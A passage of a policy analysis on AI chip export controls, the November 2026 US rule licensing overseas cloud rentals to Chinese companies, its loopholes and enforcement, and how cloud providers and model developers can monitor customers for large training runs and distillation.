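Other countries then had a reason to build alternatives to SWIFT, but this proved difficult because banks want to use the network that other banks use. Russia began work on its own messaging system in 2014, and China launched a payment system for its currency in 2015. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to allow some trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed only one transaction and closed in 2023.

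Computing power offers less of this protection. A developer that rents chips doesn't care how many others use the same cloud. Nvidia has some protection because most AI developers know its programming software, CUDA, and would have to rewrite code for another maker's chips. But a developer that can't get Nvidia's chips will do that work, and each program it rewrites makes the next move easier.

Singapore's concern about its access to frontier AI after Mythos and Fable were withdrawn suggests that governments that are not the target may also look for alternatives. But many of the data centres that governments are backing to become less dependent on American clouds still use Nvidia's chips, so governments can want independence much more than they are able to achieve it.

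The two kinds of power can also conflict. A hub's owner can see some of what a customer does as long as the customer uses the hub. If the hub cuts the customer off, the customer takes its business elsewhere and the government loses sight of it.

### Have chip controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers?

China is the main test of whether a hub loses its power by using it. Critics argue that the American controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had an interest in selling more, but Huawei's shipments in China are indeed no longer far below Nvidia's.

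Supporters of the controls answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before they were imposed. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015, seven years before the first broad controls on AI chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that Beijing would protect its chipmakers even without American controls, but it could equally suggest that Beijing had learned from the controls not to rely on Nvidia.

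The dispute depends largely on what limits Chinese production. If factories have spare capacity and lack customers, a ban on American chips brings them orders and output rises. If they already sell everything they can make, more orders mainly raise prices. Epoch AI considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main constraint, which supports the second account, at least for now. Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory also hold production back, while a ban on finished American chips increases demand for Chinese ones. Blaming "export controls" for Huawei's growth may therefore be right about the chip ban but wrong about the controls on equipment and memory.

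Higher prices and guaranteed customers still give Chinese companies money and a reason to build factories, so the effect on output could be much larger after five years than after one. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of Huawei's output shows how far the company is behind Nvidia, but not how fast the gap will close.

Controls can speed up Chinese chip production and still reduce the total computing power that Chinese developers have. The Institute for Progress forecast that at the end of 2027 these developers would have the equivalent of 3.1 million H100s in Chinese-made chips and rent another 2.8 million abroad. The forecast was made before the new US rule on renting. If a control ended all the renting, the stock of Chinese-made chips would have to be 90% larger than forecast to make up the loss. If the control increased that stock by 30%, the developers would gain about 0.9 million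 and end up about 1.9 million below the forecast total.

The balance could reverse later. Suppose the cut-off deprives Chinese developers of 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the first year, but each year Chinese factories add 0.5 million more than they otherwise would have. The second number is invented, and nobody knows the real one. On these numbers, the shortfall is gone after about four years, and from then on the United States has less power over a better-supplied rival. This is why the word "soon" matters so much in the last premise. A government that expects the most dangerous capabilities within two years gives up little by using its power over chips now. If it expects them in the late 2030s, it may need that power later, when China may no longer need the chips.

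## Licensing the data centre: the US rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to cover chip rental. BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* as an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

The rule requires a licence before a data centre outside the United States supplies Chinese companies, and some others, with more than a set amount of computing power. The data centre can still serve everyone else, so in network terms the rule is meant to remove particular links from a hub while leaving the hub open.

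### Earlier rules

Companies had some reason to think that the October 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China did not cover renting computing capacity. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that providing such capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was much broader. It was published in January 2025 and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The rule also added a control on the weights of certain closed models. Industry and US allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU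 Remote Access* (2026), and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on weights.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China itself by introducing case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. The conditions in the Federal Register limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive, and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

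### Who needs a licence

The new control on renting is in section 744.24 of the export regulations and covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company that exports these items, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, "covered companies" access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

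A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, even though Singapore is under no embargo.

The control continues to apply after delivery. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. The seller is not at fault if it had no reason to expect the change. However, it must have warned the operator about the restriction at the time of the sale (National Law Review, 2026).

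BIS reviews arrangements that cross the threshold case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. The reported cap on sales to China, 75,000 H200s per customer, is about 100 times the number that triggers a review of a rental. The rule could therefore end most large rentals or license many of them, depending on decisions BIS has yet to make.

The rule's one exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees. The system must only rank, filter or suggest, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A cluster that also trains a chatbot, even at a different time of day, doesn't qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, because ByteDance, probably the largest tenant there, needs many chips to recommend videos. Those chips can also train language models, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on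 reliable checks of what tenants run.

### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller normally knows which data centre it is supplying but not who rents space in it. To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, the seller must now obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The data centre thus screens its tenants, and the seller reviews that screening.

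The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries, which is broader than the definition of a covered company. In the earlier example, where a Chinese company indirectly holds 36% of a Singapore firm, the data centre would have to record the stake even if it decided the firm was not a covered company. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

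"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Because a seller might otherwise prefer not to ask, BIS treats a data centre's refusal or inability to answer as a red flag. BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping.

According to BIS's explanation of the rule, the control also applies when a tenant from an unrestricted country trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centre operators the right to ask tenants about such dealings. Operators may have to renegotiate those contracts, and tenants may have to do the same with their own customers.

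In the invented network from earlier sections, this is the provision that could stop R, the reseller that supplies the restricted developer T. Cloud A would have to ask R whom it serves, and could then drop R and keep its five ordinary customers. But R may lie, and A may have few ways to find out.

### How much fits under the threshold

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
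|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The rentals described earlier far exceed the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold if they are B200s.

A tenant that wants to avoid a licence could stop at 757 H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In a training run, chips might achieve 40% of that rate, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Ninety days have 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

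757 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.35 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. One site below the threshold could do about a ninth of that in 90 days, so ten such sites could together do slightly more than the full amount in the same time.

The threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which match the H100 in raw computing speed. A tenant with 757 H100s would get that many chip-hours in about five months. TPP also multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations for the same TPP. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training.

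For a recent frontier model, however, the threshold is very low. At the rate above, 757 H100s would need about 52 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and ten such sites would need more than five years. The rule could keep a developer that depends on small rentals from training at the frontier, but would not stop it from training the equivalent of a capable older model or running an open one. 757 chips could run eleven copies of Kimi K3 in the 64-chip set-up that Mozilla lists for it.

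### Linked sites and separate tenants

BIS anticipated that companies might split a large rental between several buildings, so the threshold applies to "linked data centres" as well as to single ones. Data centres are linked if they are connected, physically or digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with ten linked sites in Johor must add up what they provide to covered companies.

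The outcome is less clear if a tenant rents 757 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and links them with its own software. The tenant could use a method such as DiLoCo, in which the sites exchange results only occasionally. BIS might argue that the tenant has turned the ten sites into one. But each operator may know only about its own 757 chips, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. The arrangement would also slow the tenant's training and complicate its contracts.

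Lawyers also disagree about whether the threshold applies to each covered tenant or to all of them together. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Together they have 800, which is over the threshold, but neither exceeds it alone. WilmerHale's summary suggests adding up the access that covered companies receive at a site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the matter unresolved. BIS's wording doesn't settle the question, since its introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another.

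Adding the tenants' chips together fits the rule's purpose better. Otherwise an operator could fill a campus with Chinese tenants, each with 757 chips, and never need a licence. A cautious operator will probably add them up until BIS clarifies the point. Neither reading limits how many chips a single company can rent in total from unconnected operators.

### Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

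The rule also requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no covered company will use them. BIS says the five countries present a higher risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting other senior officials. When reviewing applications, BIS considers national security, how well the country's export controls work, and how far it cooperates on enforcement.

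This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exclusion applies only to delivery, so an American operator still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to covered companies.

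| Operator in Malaysia | Receiving advanced chips | Renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies |
|---|---|---|
| US headquarters | No country licence, but monthly reports | Licence |
| Headquarters elsewhere | Licence | Licence |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones because they can expand without waiting for BIS. It may also make the market easier to monitor. If more of the region's chips belong to American companies, BIS can ask for their records under US law and compare the monthly reports with what it finds on site. Host governments may see this as a reason to favour local operators or non-American chips.

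The rule may also make diversion harder, because a company that buys servers in Malaysia to send them to China must now get a licensing officer's approval. But a smuggler can lie on the application or set up in a country that isn't on the list. The separate control on renting is harder to avoid by moving, since it applies to data centres in any foreign country.

A third part of the rule concerns foundries. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this. Designers from the restricted countries and the five newly licensed ones will generally need approved or authorised status before a foundry can treat their chips as uncontrolled. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own design manufactured abroad, but it also affects designers in other countries. According to Holland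 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

### Routes that remain open

One point in the rule's favour is that a large Chinese developer would need a lot of effort to replace a lost cluster with rentals below the threshold. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s, they would need more than 1,300 unlinked sites with 757 chips each to keep all of it without a licence. Few operators would want to arrange so many sites, and the contracts would be hard to hide. Many small rentals would also be a poor substitute for a campus in Johor.

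Renting inside the United States would be simpler. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not apply to them. A Chinese company that loses a cluster in Malaysia could try to rent one in Texas. It might not want American intelligence agencies to be able to reach it more easily, and American cloud companies might refuse it for political reasons. The US government could also cut it off more easily later. Still, if the rule just moved Chinese developers to American data centres, it would do little to reduce their computing power.

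Selling access to a model is more complicated. A developer that answers a Chinese customer's requests from a data centre in Texas is also outside the rule. If it answers them from Singapore, the passage about "providing" models to covered companies might apply. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as requiring a licence when a company uses remote access to supply models to covered companies. The developer would then have to work out how much TPP it provides to such customers, although the same chip may switch between their requests and those of other customers within seconds.

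Few customers would reach the threshold in this way. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba produced about 58 billion tokens in 45 days, on the earlier assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange. If the model uses a trillion parameters for every token, each token takes about two trillion operations, and about 300 H100s at 10% utilisation could produce all the tokens in that time. That is less than half the threshold, and a smaller model or more efficient use of the chips would reduce the number far further. A threshold in TPP is better suited to finding training runs than distillation, which needs little computing power from the teacher's developer.

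### Enforcement abroad

If a data centre already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared, BIS gives it 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

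A data centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. For an operator outside the United States, the main risk is probably that it will be unable to buy more American chips. Suppose it would lose a profit of G by dropping its covered tenants, and a profit of F if BIS cut it off from new chips. If q is the chance that BIS discovers a violation, the operator has a financial reason to comply when:

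q × F > G

An operator that would gain $100 million by breaking the rule and lose $300 million if caught should comply if it expects BIS to catch it more than one time in three. Fines and criminal charges would add to the loss, at least for operators with staff or assets within reach of US courts.

Large operators that plan to keep growing have a high F, which gives Washington considerable power over them. The incentive to comply is weaker for an operator that has all the chips it wants, and weaker still for a shell company that can close and reopen under another name. The rule is therefore likely to work best on large campuses that are already easy to find. It would work less well if China could supply competitive chips for overseas data centres, because F would fall even for large operators.

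BIS also threatens governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more chip licences or lower its status in the export control system. These threats are more credible against a country that wants American data centres.

Malaysia had started to tighten its own supervision before the rule came out. The week before, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records could reveal missing chips and help Malaysia show BIS that its controls work, but they would not by themselves show who rents the chips that remain in the data centres.

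### Nvidia's own condition

Nvidia reportedly requires that at least 51% of an operator's business come from non-Chinese companies. It doesn't need a new law to enforce this condition because it can decline to sell to operators that don't meet it.

But Nvidia's condition is much looser than the threshold in section 744.24. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet it, if "business" is measured in computing power. That is about 65 times the amount that requires a licence. An operator with several sites might fill one of them with Chinese tenants and keep its overall share below half.

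The figure is closer to the one in a different test, which BIS uses to apply its October 2023 rule. BIS now says that exporting chips to a data centre counts as exporting them "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. Nvidia's condition would help operators stay within this limit, although it counts all Chinese customers together and the BIS test measures a single company's use. Whatever Nvidia's reasons, a supplier that earns money from every chip it sells has little incentive to set a stricter condition than the law requires.

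### The dispute over authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

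They may also have disagreed about whether BIS had the power to do so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of these, only the results of a calculation. BIS itself reasoned this way when it advised that computing services fell outside its regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly give it power over remote access, and critics can ask why it needed the bill if it already had that power.

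The defence is that BIS is regulating the chips, not the service. The United States has long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use American goods, and its export regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. On this view, an operator that starts renting to a covered company has put a controlled chip to a prohibited use, just as if it had moved the chip to a weapons laboratory. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked authority, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have.

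The defence is strongest when an operator receives new chips for a covered tenant. It is weaker when an operator accepts another customer on chips it bought years ago, because only the recipient of the service changes. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, but does not claim that the whole rule is invalid.

Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress describes the bill as restricting foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies through cloud services. That description isn't limited to data centres abroad, so the bill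 might also allow BIS to control rentals inside the United States.

The courts are less likely to settle the question quickly, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's rules in court. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, for instance when contesting a penalty, but few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to be the first to try.

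### A new reading of the 2023 rule

In the new rule, BIS also says that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips for Chinese owners or direct users. It says the control already covered a data centre's exclusive or main remote user, defined as one with more than half of the computing power. BIS adds that companies in violation should report themselves.

An operator has to apply both the old and new tests because they can give different results. A site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to one Chinese company is below the new threshold but fails the old 50% test. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 5,000 to the same company passes the 50% test but exceeds the new threshold.

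National Law Review calls the new reading of the 2023 rule retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The phrase "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads it, since a data centre built for one tenant is in a sense "for" that tenant. But the 2023 wording does not mention remote users or 50% of computing power, and BIS had said publicly that its regulations did not cover computing services. In 2025 it also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted such rentals. An operator that relied on this wording and BIS's conduct would have a strong argument that it had no fair warning.

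Law firms have supplied most of the detailed public criticism so far, and they benefit when clients think a rule is complicated. Even so, they agree on the main gaps in the text, and several are easy to check against BIS's own words. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period, directly or through trade associations.

The two deadlines put some operators in a difficult position. A licence application would presumably have to describe the covered tenants and how much they use. If a tenant has used more than half of a site since 2024, the application could give BIS evidence of past use that it now regards as a violation. An operator that stays silent to avoid this will have no licence on 17 February, and its suppliers will have to treat its silence as a red flag.

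## Monitoring a hub: what providers can see and report

A government that wants to track T, the restricted developer in the invented network, can let reseller R keep operating and read cloud A's records. The records show how much computing power R buys and when, and they may also show who R's customer is. Monitoring also gives lawful customers less reason to leave than cutting off access would, because proving who owns a company might take an afternoon and is easier than finding a new supplier. The panopticon effect may therefore outlast the chokepoint effect, at least while customers trust the government not to use monitoring to cut them off.

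Records also speed up later cut-offs. In the earlier calculation, T took one month to find a new reseller of 40 units and the government took three months to close it, so T averaged 30 units a month. If A's records let the government close each reseller after half a month, the average would fall to 40 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 13 units a month.

The drawback is that T keeps its full supply while the government only watches. That may be acceptable at the start of a year-long training run, but it is a bad choice near the end, because T keeps the finished model.

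### What a cloud company can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest AI customers and report high-risk ones. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so most customers would never notice it, and the government would adjust the threshold as technology changes. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Egan and Heim wrote with six colleagues, examined what cloud companies could check.

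| Information | What it shows | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Who claims to be renting | False documents or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly at all, since the provider counts its own machines |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job, and what kind of job | Changing how the job runs, which usually slows it down |
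| Activity and memory use of each chip | The kind of job, in more detail | The same, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and models | What the job is for | Providers do not normally see these |

Providers already collect the first three kinds of information for billing and maintenance, and some collect the fourth. Establishing ownership takes more work. The paper suggests copying banks, which sometimes commission reports on the people who ultimately control a high-risk customer. These reports are expensive, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

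The billing records set an upper limit on what a customer can have done:

maximum operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

A tenant with 5,000 H100s for 90 days can have done at most about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. At the 40% of full speed assumed earlier, the total is about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. The provider can work this out without knowing what software the tenant ran.

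Network traffic can indicate how the tenant used the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends out answers all day. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its volume or timing. A newer technique, confidential computing, also protects code and data while a chip is processing them, so even the cloud company cannot read them, though it can still see how many chips the tenant rents. *Governing Through the Cloud* expresses the hope that customers will eventually use this technique to prove facts about a job, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else.

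Splitting a job between providers hides more of it, because each provider sees only its own share. If a developer trains for 45 days with one provider and 45 with another, neither sees enough computing to trigger a report. But a provider that also tracks the number of chips in use will notice a tenant working fast enough to cross the threshold in 90 days. Shares that run at the same time are harder to spot, since each may look like a modest job. The paper argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under a well-chosen threshold, and that few providers were large enough. Neoclouds and government-backed data centres have since widened the choice. Providers could add up the shares by comparing records, but a tenant that uses a different shell company for each contract would still look like several unrelated customers.

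### Telling training from inference

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a chip's physical behaviour reveals what kind of work it is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training.

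They also invented 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each without first training it on examples of that family. It caught at least 90% of the disguised jobs in 15 of the families, but only 43–87% in the hardest cases.

These readings suit a cloud company checking its tenants, because the company controls the machines. They are less suitable for a government checking the cloud company, which could replay old readings from a harmless job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped their own probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

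Training stands out because the chip's power draw dips at the end of each step. The chip first does a great deal of arithmetic to work out how the model should change, then rewrites the model's weights, which doesn't happen in inference. Rewriting mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it draws less power than the arithmetic.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested their classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the trace the fourth disguise leaves raised its detection rate to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule after they knew the disguise, and a regulator would not have that advantage against a new one.

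Monitoring may delay a developer even when it fails to catch them, because disguising a training run slows it down. The four methods cut training speed by 28–69%, so a 90-day run would take about 125 to 290 days if the same penalties applied.

These results come from one chip and from models of at most 21 billion parameters. A regulator would also need access to the building, and would probably have to keep someone there continuously to protect the probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores a cheaper method, in which a regulator measures the power draw of a whole data centre and looks for the rhythm of one large training run among smaller jobs. It tests the idea on simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial in a working data centre.

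The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may grow harder to separate, and that developers increasingly improve results by spending more computing power on inference. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which is inference, before it learns from their scores.

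The distinction alone is not enough to apply the US rule of November 2026, because the recommender systems that the rule exempts also need training. An inspector in Johor would have to tell whether a training run was for a video recommender or a chatbot, and neither study was designed to do that.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks address smuggling more directly. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key of its own, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

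distance in km ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with it being in a data centre in Johor. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler cannot remove the delay that distance causes. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a smuggler can add delay and the network may only be busy.

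*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision of this method relatively low. The low precision matters little when distinguishing Malaysia from China, but it matters a good deal near a border with a restricted country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several servers to narrow down the position.

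Chipmakers could introduce the method through a software update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). It reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require location checks on exported AI chips.

Such a check could have shown whether the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites were still in the region.

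### What a model developer can see

Some requests a developer handles are suspicious on their own. Others become suspicious only as part of a pattern, such as one account sending thousands of similar prompts about a narrow skill, day and night.

Account linking means looking for signs that several accounts have the same owner, such as a shared payment method, activity at the same times or variations on the same prompts. No single sign proves much, since a whole university may share a network address, so a developer has to combine several. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account was no busier than an ordinary programmer's, but together the accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day.

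A reseller banned by one developer can move to another, or to a cloud company that offers the same model. Companies can respond by sharing indicators, which are details that help others recognise the same actor, such as an email domain or a set of network addresses. Comparing evidence can at least strengthen an identification, as Anthropic says it did for the laboratories it accused in February 2026.

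Indicators go out of date quickly, however, because resellers keep replacing their accounts and addresses. Sharing can also spread mistakes. A small company that one developer lists wrongly could lose access to every major model without learning why, so a shared list needs expiry dates and a way to appeal. Competition law is another obstacle because the companies sharing customer details are rivals.

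### Verified access for cyber work

A developer cannot judge many cyber requests by their content, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Under verified access, the developer's response depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI started such a programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added further tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April.

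OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Members of its first tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals from several models when they do defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. The most capable general models, including Astra, keep their standard safeguards for this tier. Daybreak Red is normally open only to approved organisations. It covers authorised penetration tests and includes specialised cyber models, one of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

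Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device required to use their access, so a thief can't get in with a password alone. Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, which rules out the intermediaries that make ordinary model access hard to trace.

The tiers should make monitoring easier. If someone misuses a specialised model, OpenAI has relatively few suspects and knows who they are. As professional testers join the programme, outsiders who keep asking for working exploits also stand out more. But an approved employee can still pass answers to someone else, and a criminal can download an open model such as GLM-5.3 without showing identification. It is also unclear from the published rules how often OpenAI rejects honest applicants or accepts dishonest ones.

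### False alarms

Suppose distillers own 100 of a developer's million accounts, and the developer has a test that detects 95% of bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A cloud company applies an equally accurate test to its 200 largest tenants, ten of which are breaking the rules.

| | Developer's accounts | Large cloud tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Breaking the rules | 100 | 10 |
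| True alarms | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1.9 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 83% |

The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers:

share = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of customers breaking the rules. The two tests are equally accurate, but the base rate is 5% among the large tenants and 0.01% among the accounts. For half of its alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

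A second test on the flagged accounts would help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a researcher whose usage resembles a distiller's may trigger both tests.

The cloud company has a milder version of the same problem. It gets 1.9 false alarms each time it tests its tenants, or about 99 a year if it tests every week. With the false positive rate of Rahman and Tajdari, it would get almost six each time. It can reduce false alarms by taking ten readings and raising an alarm only if at least three look suspicious. The chance of a false alarm then falls from 1% to about 0.01%, and the company still catches about 95% of jobs whose disguise works on half of the readings. These figures again assume independent errors, but a harmless job that resembles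 a forbidden one today will probably resemble it tomorrow.

Detecting a training run also doesn't establish wrongdoing, since most tenants are allowed to train whatever they like. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests asking large customers to declare what they plan to run, then investigating if their actual use doesn't match.

Large cloud tenants are therefore the best place for close monitoring. A government has the resources to investigate eleven companies, and a wrongly suspected company can clear itself by showing its records. For a million accounts, an alarm should lead to a simple, reversible step, such as a request for identification, and human investigators should concentrate on groups of linked accounts.

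This favours searching for large training runs, which matter most for competition between states. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one account and a few dozen requests. A model that refuses dangerous requests from everyone is more useful against such a person than a test that tries to identify one customer in a million.

### The American proposal of 2024

A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and find out whether they were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Foreign resellers of their services would have had to run similar checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security said at the time.

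The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not by itself end the proposal, which was also based on a 2021 order on cyber-attacks.

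Customer checks have since been introduced through chip licences. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, an exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Under the November rule, chip sellers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres screen their tenants. Neither rule covers a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, though the 2024 proposal would have.

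### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported GPUs and then shipped them abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

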